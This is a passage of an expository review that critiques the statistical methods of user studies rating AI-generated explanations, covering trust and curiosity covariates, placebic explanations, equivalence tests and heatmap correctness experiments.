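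A proper test would analyse all 18 statements together and compare a model with six dimensions, or two, against a model with one. Rossberg and colleagues did this for their scale of feature understandability. Colquitt and colleagues write that the sorting method was originally meant as a pretest for such an analysis, because researchers kept finding too late that statements loaded on the wrong construct. The business-process team did the sorting but did not report the joint analysis.

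Forty-seven people would have been a small sample for the analysis anyway. It would have to estimate 153 pairwise correlations among the 18 statements, and with 47 respondents an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.25 to 0.69. Statements may correlate at 0.6 within a dimension and 0.4 across dimensions, and errors of this size could easily hide that difference. A common rule of thumb is ten respondents per statement, or 180 people. Each respondent rated three explanations, giving 141 sets of answers, but answers from the same person are not independent, so they provide less information than answers from 141 people.

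Limonad and colleagues later used the same 24 statements, reworded for tax refunds, with 128 people who gave 256 sets of ratings. They report neither alpha nor a factor analysis. They published their data, so other researchers could run the joint test on a much larger sample than the original.

### Higher fidelity, lower interpretability

Fahland and colleagues report that perceived fidelity rose and perceived interpretability fell in all three domains when the prompt included additional information. They had expected both to improve. The table shows the average ratings before any adjustment for trust and curiosity.

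| Domain | Inputs in both versions | Added input | Fidelity without and with it | Interpretability without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza delivery | Feature importance | Process view | 3.86, 4.44 | 4.16, 3.98 |
| Parking fines | Process view, feature importance | Causal view | 3.23, 3.71 | 3.63, 2.56 |
| Loan approval | Process view | Causal view | 3.62, 4.05 | 3.25, 3.31 |

Fidelity rose by about half a point in each domain. The fall in interpretability came mostly from the parking fines, where it was more than a full point. Interpretability barely changed for loan approval, with a rise of 0.06 points before adjustment and a fall of 0.04 after it.

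The parking result also depends on which group saw which explanation, and the paper is inconsistent about this. The table of experimental conditions lists the causal view for the group that gave the higher fidelity ratings, but a later passage lists it for the other group. The team's interpretation follows the table. If the later passage were right, the causal view would have lowered fidelity ratings and raised interpretability ratings, reversing the main evidence for the trade-off.

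In the pizza domain, the single interpretability score combines dimensions that moved in opposite directions when the process view was added. Compactness fell by 0.60 points and clarity by 0.32, but comprehensibility rose by 0.37. Readers apparently found the explanation less concise but closer to their own understanding of the problem. Compactness, which contributed most to the fall in the overall score, had an alpha of 0.49.

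The same breakdown is less useful for fidelity, because the paper prints identical soundness and causability figures for pizza delivery and loan approval. These figures are consistent with the overall fidelity score for loans but not for pizza, so the pizza figures are probably the misprint, which leaves no usable soundness result for pizza delivery. For parking fines, the causal view improved completeness most (0.86 points), followed by soundness (0.44) and then causability, the dimension about causes (0.16).

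This trade-off is plausible, since an explanation that covers more of the process is likely to be longer and harder to follow. The team did not limit the length of GPT-4's answers, and it suggests that asking for two or three sentences might keep the gain in fidelity while making the explanations easier to follow. But brevity alone may not be enough. In the tax-refund study by Limonad and colleagues, the explanations from the language model FLAN-UL2 were the most compact, and they had the lowest average ratings for both interpretability and fidelity.

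## Trust and curiosity in the business-process and tax-refund studies

In the business-process study, Fahland and colleagues report statistically significant effects only after adjusting for how much people trusted the language model and how curious they were about the problem. Without that adjustment, extra input to GPT-4 made no statistically significant difference to perceived fidelity in any of the three domains. Limonad and colleagues made the same adjustment when they compared four models on tax refunds. The conclusions of both studies therefore depend on whether the adjustment is sound and on what the adjusted tests tested.

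### Why trusting or curious readers might give different ratings

Suppose two taxpayers receive the same message about a late refund. One uses a chatbot every day and has rarely caught it in a mistake, so she assumes the message is right and rates it 6. The other has read about lawyers who cited court cases that an AI system made up, and he rates it 3. The difference comes from the readers. If more of the trusting readers end up in one group of an experiment, that group's explanation will look better than it is. With groups of 24 and 23 people, this can easily happen by chance.

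In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) asked 136 participants to judge whether answers to reading-comprehension questions were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants who reported more trust in the AI judged less accurately, with a correlation of −0.38, which is some evidence that trusting readers are less critical. But the correlation doesn't show that trust made anyone careless, because participants reported their trust at the end, and those who had spotted errors probably trusted the AI less as a result.

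Curiosity's effect on a rating is harder to predict. According to *Measures for explainable AI*, people become curious when they notice a gap in their knowledge or when something violates their expectations. A taxpayer who expected her refund in May might be grateful for any reason, or she might rate the message lower because "manual review" doesn't tell her what she wanted to know. Explanations can also suppress curiosity, for example by overwhelming people with detail, leaving no room for questions or making them feel ignorant.

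Hoffman's team therefore proposes a short checklist for users to fill in whenever they ask for an explanation. It lists six reasons for asking, such as wanting to know what the AI will do next or having been surprised by what it did. Researchers can count the ticks to measure the depth of a user's curiosity. Users complete the checklist before they get the explanation, whereas the business-process questionnaire measured curiosity afterwards.

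That difference in timing matters because curiosity measured after reading an explanation is partly a reaction to it, or at least shares a cause with how satisfying people find it. In *Motivated to learn* (Liquin and Lombrozo, 2021), 396 adults rated their curiosity about a question, such as why the angle of the sun affects the seasons, then read a textbook explanation and rated their curiosity again. Their curiosity fell moderately after reading (d = 0.48), but people who found the explanation more satisfying were more curious afterwards, both about the original question and about related ones. Liquin and Lombrozo did not test whether satisfaction causes the later curiosity, and they note that a feeling of having learned something could produce both.

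### What the adjusted tests tested

Analysis of covariance, or ANCOVA, compares groups while allowing for other measured variables, called covariates. The model for the business-process study is

rating = baseline + group effect + b × trust + c × curiosity + error

The group effect is the predicted difference between two readers who saw different explanations but reported the same trust and curiosity.

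Eta squared is the share of the total variation in ratings that goes with a variable. For the covariates, both teams report a version called partial eta squared, which sets aside the variation that the other variables in the model account for:

partial eta squared = variation due to the variable / (variation due to the variable + unexplained variation)

For fidelity, trust had a partial eta squared of 0.29 in the pizza domain, 0.11 for parking fines and 0.54 for loan approval. In the loan domain, trust therefore accounted for slightly more variation than the model left unexplained. Curiosity had a significant effect in only two of the six analyses, with a partial eta squared of 0.13 in both.

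Fahland and colleagues conclude that, with trust and curiosity in the statistical model, the information given to GPT-4 significantly affected both fidelity and interpretability in every domain. This conclusion doesn't follow from their results. For the interpretability of the loan explanations, they report F(3,44) = 10.56 with p < 0.001 and call the effect substantial, but the two groups' adjusted averages differed by only 0.04 on a seven-point scale (3.27 and 3.31).

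An F statistic compares the variation that a set of variables explains with the variation left over, and the first number in brackets is the number of parameters in the set. A comparison of two groups has one parameter, but this model has three, for group, trust and curiosity, so a significant result means that at least one of them helps to predict the rating. Trust does, so the result would be significant even if the two explanations were equally good. For loan interpretability, the whole model has an eta squared of 0.424, and trust alone has a partial eta squared of 0.42.

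The team also writes that trust and curiosity "moderated" the effect. A moderator changes the size of an effect. For example, the causal view might improve ratings only among people who trusted GPT-4. Testing this requires an extra term that combines group with trust, which a model with three parameters can't include.

The paper doesn't give a separate test of the group effect, but its adjusted averages and standard errors allow an approximate one. For pizza fidelity, the averages are 4.46 and 3.84, each with a standard error of 0.22, so

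t = (4.46 − 3.84) / √(0.22² + 0.22²) ≈ 2.0

With this sample, t has to exceed about 2.02 to be significant at the 5% level. The t values in the table are recalculated this way from rounded figures; the team did not report them. They are slightly too large if the groups differed in trust or curiosity.

| Rating and domain | Adjusted effect of extra input | Recalculated t for group | Reported F for whole model | Partial eta squared for trust |
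|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, pizza delivery | +0.62 | 2.0 | 7.60 | 0.29 |
| Fidelity, parking fines | +0.31 | 1.1 | 3.67 | 0.11 |
| Fidelity, loan approval | +0.37 | 1.9 | 19.16 | 0.54 |
| Interpretability, pizza delivery | −0.12 | −0.5 | 5.08 | 0.25 |
| Interpretability, parking fines | −1.28 | −5.2 | 9.84 | 0.14 |
| Interpretability, loan approval | −0.04 | −0.2 | 10.56 | 0.42 |

All six whole-model tests were significant, but the only clear group effect is the fall in interpretability for parking fines, which was already significant before the adjustment. The fidelity effects for pizza and loans are borderline, and the one for parking fines could easily be chance.

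The evidence for higher fidelity is stronger than these separate tests suggest, however. The group that saw the fuller version for pizza and loans saw the thinner one for parking fines, so one group's generally higher ratings could not explain all three differences. The unadjusted differences of 0.58, 0.48 and 0.43 add up to 1.49. If each person's ratings in different domains are unrelated or positively related, the standard error of this sum is at most about 0.55, which gives a t of at least 2.7. This is another unplanned recalculation, and it assumes that the paper's table of conditions, not the later passage that contradicts it, is right about who saw the causal view for parking fines. With those caveats, it seems likely that the extra information raised perceived fidelity, at least for these six texts.

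### Four models and one tax office

For the tax-refund study, Limonad and colleagues recruited 128 people through an EU project on AI in government and its partners' networks. Nearly all were taxpayers, but not typical ones, since about three quarters had a graduate education and 93% rated their digital skills at 5 or higher out of 7.

The study covered three cases. In one, the tax office asks an applicant to correct and resubmit a form because the income statements for March and June are missing. In another, a refund is $100 short because of an old debt, and in the third, an application seems to be stuck. Four models released in 2023 and 2024 each wrote an explanation for every case. The prompts described the refund process and which steps cause which, limited explanations to 150 words and excluded any actions the applicant had to take. Each participant rated two explanations by different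 models, with a reference explanation for comparison.

| Model | Number of ratings | Fidelity, raw and adjusted | Interpretability, raw and adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3 8B (IBM) | 52 | 4.81, 4.81 | 4.54, 4.55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 52 | 5.05, 4.95 | 4.44, 4.35 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 76 | 4.93, 4.85 | 4.44, 4.37 |
| FLAN-UL2 20B (Google) | 76 | 4.04, 4.18 | 4.17, 4.30 |

The analysis adjusts for trust, curiosity, digital literacy and expertise in business processes. Trust had a partial eta squared of 0.51 for fidelity and 0.485 for interpretability. Curiosity had statistically significant but tiny effects, at 0.024 and 0.019, and digital literacy and expertise had no detectable effect.

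Limonad and colleagues cite F(7,248) = 48.41 for fidelity and 36.87 for interpretability as evidence that the choice of model affected both ratings. But comparing four models takes only three of the seven parameters, and the other four belong to the covariates, so these are again tests of the models and covariates together.

Recalculating from the adjusted averages and their standard errors gives an F of about 11 for the differences between models in fidelity and about 1.1 for those in interpretability. The threshold for significance is about 2.6. The raw averages and standard deviations give 9.8 and 1.3. So the choice of model clearly affected perceived fidelity, whether or not one adjusts for trust, but there is little evidence that it affected interpretability. The team's own comparison is consistent with this, since even the most and least interpretable of the six models differed only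 at p < 0.1.

A tax office could reasonably conclude from this that it should avoid FLAN-UL2. The other three models differ too little to rank, and there are only three texts per model.

The analysis also treats the 256 ratings as if they came from 256 people. A person who is generous to one explanation is probably generous to the next, so the second rating adds less information than one from a new participant. If the two ratings correlate at 0.5, the data carry roughly as much information about differences between people as 171 independent ratings would. That would not threaten the result for trust, which had an F value of 258. But when the same people rate both models in a comparison, ignoring the pairing usually makes the test less sensitive. A mixed-effects model, which gives each person their own baseline, would handle both problems.

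### Adjusting for something the explanation may have changed

In both studies, people answered the trust questions after reading an explanation, alongside the questions about its quality. Fahland and colleagues treat trust as something readers bring with them. But according to the work they cite for including it, operators tend to trust automation when they can understand its algorithms, which would make trust partly a result of good explanations. In the model of explanation in *Measures for explainable AI*, appropriate trust also comes at the end of the process, after explanations have improved the user's understanding. Limonad and colleagues open their paper by saying that the quality of explanations is key to gaining trust.

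If a better explanation raises trust, then adjusting for trust removes part of the effect that the study set out to measure. With one covariate, the calculation is

adjusted difference = raw difference − slope × difference in average trust

where the slope is how much the rating rises, within a group, for each extra point of trust.

In a hypothetical example, three people read version A of an explanation and rate its fidelity 3, 4 and 5. Three similar people read version B, which is better, and rate it 4, 5 and 6. Each person then gives the tool a trust score equal to their fidelity rating, because they have only the explanation to judge it by. The raw difference in mean fidelity is 1 point. The slope of fidelity on trust is 1, and the readers of B report 1 point more trust, so the adjusted difference is 1 − 1 × 1 = 0. Adjusting for trust has therefore removed a real improvement that readers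 noticed.

The adjustment can even make the better version look worse. Suppose half the readers in each group are sceptics, and version B raises everyone's fidelity rating by half a point and everyone's trust by a full point:

| Reader | Version A: fidelity, trust | Version B: fidelity, trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 2.5, 3 | 3.0, 4 |
| Other reader | 4.0, 4 | 4.5, 5 |

Holding trust at 4 means comparing sceptics who read B with non-sceptics who read A. The sceptics rate B at 3.0 and the non-sceptics rate A at 4.0, so B seems a full point worse, although every reader would rate B half a point higher than A.

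This example follows the logic of one in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018), in which a civics class makes some students more interested in politics and researchers then compare voter turnout among students with low interest. Students who are still uninterested after the class are unusually hard to mobilise and often come from poorer families, so the class can appear to reduce turnout. Montgomery and colleagues show that this kind of bias can go in either direction and be of any size, and that a larger sample doesn't remove it. They also found that 35 of 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014 had made this mistake by adjusting for, or selecting on, something that the treatment could have affected.

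In the tax-refund study, the difference in fidelity between GPT-4o and FLAN-UL2 was 0.90 points before the adjustment and 0.67 after it. Trust accounts for most of the adjustment, so people presumably reported less trust after reading FLAN-UL2's explanations. The numbers of ratings are consistent with the same 76 people having rated both models. If so, they brought the same general attitude to both, so their lower trust was probably a reaction to what FLAN-UL2 wrote, and the adjustment removed about a quarter of a real difference.

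The business-process figures contain a weaker hint of the same kind. The same 47 people took part in all three domains, so if the two groups had a lasting difference in trust, the adjustment should have moved each group's average in the same direction every time. Instead, for parking fines and loans, it lowered the ratings of whichever group had seen the causal view. But these shifts are only 0.03 to 0.11 points, and the pizza domain has no causal view to compare.

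Pafla and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the type of explanation can change trust. They randomly assigned people to different types of explanation and asked about trust after eight answers. Participants who saw passages extracted from the source text trusted the AI more than those who saw explanations by ChatGPT. This result needs replication, because each of these groups had only 15 people and it was the only significant result among six comparisons of satisfaction, trust and curiosity.

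### When both answers come from one general impression

Trust and perceived quality could also be correlated without either causing the other. A halo effect could produce such a correlation, as could other forms of common method variance, the variation two measures share because of how researchers collected them, for example from the same person, in the same sitting and on the same seven-point scale. Someone who habitually ticks 6 will appear both to trust the tool and to think highly of its explanations.

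Liquin and Lombrozo produced something very like a halo effect in an experiment with 204 people. Participants first took a sham test that supposedly identified what kinds of explanation suited them. They then read ten short explanations, each with a randomly assigned label. For one group, the labels predicted high or low learning. A "high learning" label raised participants' ratings of how much they had learned by 0.22 standard deviations and their satisfaction ratings by 0.24, although these labels were only about learning. For the other group, the labels predicted satisfaction, and they raised ratings of learning by 0.29 standard deviations.

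As a control, participants rated how much each explanation reminded them of a film or TV show. The learning labels had no detectable effect on these ratings and the satisfaction labels had only a small one, so participants weren't just giving higher ratings on every question. A cue about one quality of an explanation apparently also affected their judgements of another.

The tax-refund data suggest that a general tendency to choose high numbers is not the main reason for the strong association between trust and the quality ratings. Participants also rated their own digital literacy and process expertise on the same 1 to 7 scale, so this tendency should have linked those self-ratings to the quality ratings as well. They had almost no association with the quality ratings once trust was in the model. Digital literacy is a weak check because most participants gave similar answers, but their answers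 about process expertise varied widely.

Trust and fidelity ratings therefore seem to be related because both partly reflect people's opinion of the explanation or the tool. The overlapping wording of the trust and soundness statements makes this more likely. The partial eta squared of 0.51 probably overstates how much people's prior trust influences their ratings, because it also includes any trust that the explanation created and any general impression that influenced both answers.

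### Measuring trust so that it can be used

The simplest improvement would be to ask about trust before people see an explanation, so that the explanation can't affect their answers. Pafla and colleagues did this for curiosity, using an adapted version of Hoffman's checklist, but they asked about trust only at the end. In a study like the tax-refund one, the questions would have to come before the first of the two explanations, because trust measured between them could already reflect the first.

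A drawback of asking first is that a taxpayer who has just answered three questions about whether she trusts AI may read the message more suspiciously. *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses the trade-off between asking before and asking after in studies of whether an effect differs between kinds of people. It shows that, without further assumptions, neither is enough to establish even whether the effect is larger or smaller in one group than in another. Blackwell and colleagues cite two political survey studies which found that the timing made little difference in practice, but they caution against assuming that the same holds elsewhere.

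They also examine a design that randomly assigns participants to answer the questions before or after the treatment. This design would allow two checks in a study of explanations. If quality ratings differ between people who answered the trust questions first and those who answered them last, asking about trust affects the ratings. If average trust among those who answered last depends on which explanation they read, trust is partly a consequence of the explanation. Researchers could also ask about trust in a separate survey a week or two earlier, when the questions are less likely to affect how people read the explanation.

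None of these designs shows whether trust itself changes ratings, because trusting people may differ from others in many ways. To find out, researchers would have to vary trust at random. They could show some participants cases the tool handled well and others cases it got wrong, then ask everyone to rate the same explanation. Both sets of cases can be real, which avoids the deception in the sham test. If the researchers also vary the explanation at random, they can test whether trust is a moderator by checking whether the better explanation raises ratings more among people who saw the tool's successes.

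Better wording would help to separate trust from soundness. A statement about relying on this tool for correct explanations can lead readers to judge the text again, whereas one such as "I usually believe what chatbots tell me" measures an attitude they held before the explanation. Hoffman's trust scale is not an obvious replacement, because it also has items on whether the tool is correct and gives the right answers.

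Researchers can also estimate the general impression with a joint factor analysis that has one factor influencing every answer and separate factors for soundness, clarity, trust and so on. If the soundness statements share little beyond the general factor, people are not really judging truth separately from their general impression. An unrelated question, like the one about films, would help detect habits in how people use the rating scale, regardless of what is asked.

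### Reasons to keep the covariates

Experiments usually include covariates to improve precision. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, but people differ a lot in how they rate, which makes real effects harder to see. In the loan domain, the adjustment reduced the standard error of each group's average fidelity from 0.21 to 0.14. Without the adjustment, the same reduction would have taken more than twice as many participants. If trust had been measured beforehand, this would have been a large gain from three extra questions, and the adjustment would also have corrected for any chance difference in trust between two small groups.

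Covariates are even more useful when nobody assigned the groups at random. If a tax office compares ratings from two regions, and people in one of them have long distrusted online services, the raw averages reflect that distrust as well as the quality of the messages. Adjusting for the trust people reported before they received a message would make the comparison fairer, although the regions may also differ in other ways.

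Trust is also worth measuring for its own sake. An office whose ratings fall would want to know whether its messages have become worse or people have lost confidence in AI after a scandal. But if a randomised comparison of explanations measures trust only afterwards, the unadjusted difference should be the main result. An adjusted figure can appear next to it, with a separate test for the explanations.

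## The Social Security study: ratings of explanations that say nothing new

Every explanation in the business-process and tax-refund studies contained some relevant information, so neither study shows how people rate an explanation that contains none. For example, a tax office might write that a refund is late because the office has not paid it yet. This is phrased as a reason but tells the taxpayer nothing new. Researchers call this a placebic explanation.

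### From a photocopier to a diet app

The idea goes back to an experiment in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter asked 120 people at a university photocopier for permission to go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed without a reason, 93% agreed when given the empty reason that the experimenter had to make copies, and 94% agreed when the reason was being in a rush. When the favour was large, 24% agreed with either no reason or the empty one, and 42% agreed when the reason was being in a rush.

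These data are too limited to show that any reason works, although later writers have often cited them as evidence that it does. The small-favour groups had only 15 or 16 people each. A blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), calculates that the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5% to 50% across favours of both sizes, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points. A partial replication in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) did not reproduce the original result.

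Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to AI in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for a mother who dislikes salad. One group read placebic explanations, for example that the app needed her details because they were necessary for the algorithm. A second group read real explanations, and a third read none. Median answers to most of the trust questions were higher in both explanation groups than in the third group. Four of the ten people in each explanation group chose the salad that the app recommended, compared with nobody in the third group.

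Groups of ten are too small to establish much, and the team reported its results only descriptively. Its most useful suggestion was to compare new explanations with placebic ones, not just with no explanation, to separate the effect of the content from the effect of getting any explanation. This is still good advice for experiments that measure outcomes with ratings, such as *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), which examines how explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol affect perceived understanding and trust.

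### Learning when to claim a pension

Americans can start claiming Social Security retirement benefits at any age from 62 to 70, and their monthly payments are larger if they wait. The best age depends on how long they will live, the size of their basic benefit and whether they are married. A team at the University of Tulsa used this problem in *Beyond Satisfaction* because few people know the answers and an online calculator provides a ground truth.

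The team recruited 189 people in the US and divided them into three groups of 63. Everyone first practised on ten made-up cases, choosing filing ages with a slider and then seeing the best ages. One group got no further help, one also read placebic explanations, and one also read actionable explanations, which gave new information that people could use in later cases. The explanations appeared as messages from an AI agent, but the researchers had written them.

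In one case, a single person with a long life ahead should file at 70. The placebic explanation was that filing at 70 brings this person the most money in the long run, which participants already knew from the answer on the screen. The actionable explanation was that someone who will live long should file late to get larger monthly payments. Both explanations are true, but only the actionable one helps participants answer the next case.

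Participants then took a test with ten new cases and no explanations, and earned a bonus for accuracy. The table shows how many years their choices were from the best age.

| Explanations in practice | Average error in practice | Average error in test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.95 | 2.52 |

In the test, the actionable group was about half a year more accurate than the placebic group (p = 0.0025). Its advantage of 0.35 years over the group without explanations was not significant (p = 0.073). But the actionable group earned significantly higher bonuses than both the placebic group (p = 0.0075) and the group without explanations (p = 0.036).

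The two measures can disagree because the bonus for each choice fell by a quarter per year of error and reached zero at four years. Someone whose two choices are off by 0 and 8 years has the same average error as someone who is off by 4 years both times, but earns one full bonus instead of none.

The actionable explanations probably helped a little. A person who always chose 66 would never be more than four years off, and even the best group was off by 2.5 years on average. Most of the gap between the actionable and placebic groups (0.41 of the 0.53 years) was already there during practice. People may have learned quickly from the first few explanations, but the study had no initial test to confirm this.

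### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

After the test, participants rated nine statements on a seven-point scale. The statements resemble those of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale and form three measures:

- **Satisfaction with practice** covers how well the practice section prepared people for the test.
- **Satisfaction with the agent** covers whether they enjoyed the agent, enjoyed working with it and were satisfied with its explanations.
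- **Explanatory power** covers whether the explanations helped them understand the cases and gave them insight for later ones.

None of these measures differed significantly between the placebic and actionable groups. A small study can easily miss a real difference, so this result doesn't show that people rated the two kinds of explanation equally. For example, if five people rate one message and five others rate another, and ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, a one-point difference between the average ratings is far from significant.

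To support a claim of equality, researchers can use an equivalence test. They first choose a bound, which is the smallest difference they would care about, and then test whether the data rule out differences that large in either direction. Lakens (2017) explains the usual procedure in *Equivalence Tests*. It consists of two one-sided t-tests:

t (lower) = (difference + bound) / standard error

t (upper) = (difference − bound) / standard error

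With 126 people and a 5% significance level, the first value must be above about 1.66 and the second below −1.66. Both conditions hold exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the bounds. A study can also show neither a difference nor equivalence, which Lakens calls undetermined.

The Tulsa team set the bound at half a point. The p-values below are the team's, while the differences and intervals are recalculated from its test statistics. Positive differences favour the actionable explanations.

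| Measure | Difference in points | 90% interval | p for a difference | p for equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with practice | 0.33 | −0.09 to 0.75 | 0.451 | 0.253 |
| Satisfaction with the agent | 0.05 | −0.39 to 0.49 | 0.843 | 0.048 |
| Explanatory power | 0.44 | 0.01 to 0.88 | 0.091 | 0.416 |

Only satisfaction with the agent passed the equivalence test, which used a bound of half a point. It would have failed with a bound of 0.45 points, so the choice of bound matters. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) recommends choosing and justifying the bound before seeing the data. The Tulsa team's only stated reason for using half a point is that the scale has seven points.

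The result for explanatory power is inconclusive. People may have found the actionable explanations hardly more helpful than the placebic ones, or almost a full point more helpful.

The study was also too small to have much chance of showing equivalence. Half a point is about a third of a standard deviation in these ratings. By Lakens's formula, the study would have needed about 150 people per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within that bound. With 63 per group, the chance was less than 20%, even if people liked both kinds of explanation equally.

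Researchers still treat non-significant differences as evidence of equality. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of energy forecasts on two language models, which stood in for human readers. On a five-point scale, the models' average confidence in their own answers was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right explanation and 3.90 with one written for a different week.

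The difference in confidence between the right and the mismatched explanations was not significant (p = 0.12). The team concluded that the presence of text, rather than its content, had raised confidence, but a non-significant difference can't establish that content had no effect. The increase in confidence from the mismatched explanations was not quite significant either (p = 0.051).

### How far the main claim holds

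According to the abstract of *Beyond Satisfaction*, users rated placebic and actionable explanations as equally satisfying. This is based on the measure of satisfaction with the agent, but two of its three statements are about enjoying the agent and only one mentions the explanations. A safer conclusion is that people liked the agent about equally with either kind of explanation. On the measure that is entirely about the explanations, ratings leaned towards the actionable ones.

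The study also doesn't show that people prefer an empty explanation to none. The group without explanations answered only the statements about practice, and its satisfaction did not differ significantly from the placebic group's (p = 0.61). The team had expected the placebic group to be more satisfied.

The results suggest that a test of what people learned is more sensitive than a survey. Compared with the placebic explanations, the actionable ones improved test accuracy by about 0.6 standard deviations but ratings of explanatory power by only 0.3. According to Lakens, a study needs 176 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3. For a difference of 0.6, it needs about 45. If the same ratio held for tax messages, an office that tested people's understanding would need about a quarter as many participants as one that asked how helpful they found the message.

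None of this is about correctness, because the placebic explanations were true. The team deliberately left out false and misleading ones.

### Whether success raises ratings

People who did better on the test gave higher ratings for explanatory power (correlation with error, r = −0.32) and for the practice section (r = −0.39). Satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to error (r = −0.07). The Tulsa team concludes that satisfaction and perceived explanatory power are unreliable indicators of an explanation's quality, because they depend on how well the user performs.

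The correlation for the practice section is expected, since its statements are about preparation for a test whose results people had just seen. The correlation for explanatory power is more surprising. Participants saw their errors and bonuses during the test and filled in the survey afterwards, so those who had earned a good bonus may have looked back more favourably on the explanations. Similarly, a taxpayer whose refund arrives the next morning may rate the office's message more highly than one who waits another six weeks.

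An experiment by Sauer and Sonderegger (2011) shows that experiences can affect ratings in this way. They had 60 people carry out tasks on mobile phones and arranged for some to have a bad experience first. Those people gave lower usability ratings, although they performed no worse on the later tasks.

But the correlation could also mean that the ratings carry information. People who understood an explanation should do better in the test, and they are right to report that it helped. *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (Sauro and Lewis, 2009) analysed 90 usability tests and found correlations of 0.44 to 0.60 between measures of performance and satisfaction when people rated each task, but only 0.16 to 0.24 when they gave a single satisfaction rating for the whole test. The paper interprets the results as evidence that the measures partly reflect an underlying usability. By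 comparison, the correlation of 0.32 here is fairly high for a survey at the end of a study.

The placebic group could help decide between these interpretations. Its explanations contained nothing that could improve performance, so if its more accurate members also rated explanatory power higher, the reason must be something else, such as pleasure at doing well or being more diligent in general. In the actionable group, real help from the explanations could also contribute.

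The published correlation of 0.32 combines both groups, but a rough calculation from the group averages suggests that the difference between the groups accounts for only about 0.04 of it. Most of the correlation therefore seems to be among people who read the same kind of explanation. Success may have influenced their ratings, or some people in the actionable group may have understood their explanations better than others. Separate correlations for the two groups would be more informative. In the heatmap study by Baer and colleagues, ratings correlated with accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, which fits better with the idea that ratings carry some information.

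A more direct experiment would give a random half of the participants easier test cases after everyone had read the same explanations. If that half rated the explanations more highly, their success would be the reason. A simpler precaution is to ask for the ratings before the test.

### The chess-puzzle study

The same team, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), had already compared placebic and actionable explanations in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*. Participants practised chess puzzles about forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, in which a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one. After a wrong move, a typical placebic explanation was that the recommended move was the most advantageous, while the actionable version was that it forked the king and rook with a pawn.

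The test score combined speed with the number of moves. It averaged 0.129 in the actionable group, 0.110 in the group without explanations and 0.102 in the placebic group. As with average error in the Social Security study, only the difference between the actionable and placebic groups was significant (p = 0.024). None of the three ratings differed significantly between groups, but this time the placebic explanations tended to be rated higher for explanatory power.

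The chess study adds little evidence that the ratings are equal. Its survey had only 29 to 35 people per group, and the team ran no equivalence test. By Lakens's figures, such a test with groups of that size would have a good chance of ruling out only differences larger than about 0.7 standard deviations.

The performance result has a different weakness, because the team removed attempts that were incomplete, took more than five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes. This cut the test data from 97 people to 70. The actionable group lost 12 of its 37 members, and the placebic group lost 6 of 31. The explanations may have affected who gave up or made many mistakes, so this is the kind of selection after treatment that Montgomery and colleagues warn about. If the filter removed more of the weakest players from the actionable group, that alone would have raised that group's average.

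The chess study's data don't fully support the claim in its abstract that most explanations increase satisfaction "regardless of quality or correctness". The experiment included no false explanations, and participants who received no explanations were not significantly less satisfied. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that the explanations annoyed some participants, because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

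## The heatmap study: ratings when correctness is set in advance

The Social Security and chess studies could not show whether ratings fall when an explanation is wrong. Baer and colleagues tested this more directly by setting the correctness of every explanation in advance, then measuring how well people could predict an AI system's behavior and how well they felt they understood it.

### A curve with a hidden bump

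A heatmap explanation highlights the parts of an input that supposedly led to an AI system's output. With a real model, researchers usually don't know which parts actually did. Even a model that classifies nearly every case correctly may rely on something other than the feature its developers intended.

Baer's team avoided this problem by using synthetic data and no model. A program generated curves of 200 points that rose and fell at random, then added a bump or a dip to 30 neighbouring points. Curves with a bump belonged to class A and curves with a dip to class B. The team told participants that an AI had classified the curves, and the answer they attributed to it was always the true class. The correct explanation was therefore the stretch with the bump or dip.

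That stretch is hard to find without help because the bump is one unit high, while the random part of the curve typically drifts by about 0.8 units over 30 points. The heatmap showed people where to look without giving away the answer, since bumps and dips are highlighted in the same colours.

The team made an explanation less correct by shifting the highlight sideways. At 70% correctness, about 21 of the 30 highlighted points were in the right place and the rest were next to it. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike, so nobody could recognise a bad one from its appearance.

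Correctness here means faithfulness, but the simulated AI never made a mistake, so a faithful explanation was also correct about the task. The study therefore can't show how people would rate a faithful explanation of a wrong decision, such as a message telling the taxpayer that the software had failed to read her scan.

### Testing people by forward simulation

The team recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and randomly assigned each person to heatmaps with 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correctness. Participants first predicted how the AI would classify 20 practice curves, seeing its answer after each prediction. They then predicted its classifications of 20 new curves without feedback. Their accuracy was the share of these new curves they got right, and guessing would give 0.50 on average.

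This is a forward simulation test. In a related test, counterfactual simulation, people change a detail of a case so that the AI gives a different output. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses both to check whether people have an accurate idea of how the AI decides.

Such tests can easily go wrong. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) point out that some explanations state or strongly imply the output, so people can read it off. They therefore used different cases for the explanations and the forward simulation test. They also included equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, because people can often predict an accurate system's output by working out the right answer themselves. For example, a clerk who sees that a return is incomplete can guess that the software will hold it, even if he knows nothing about the software.

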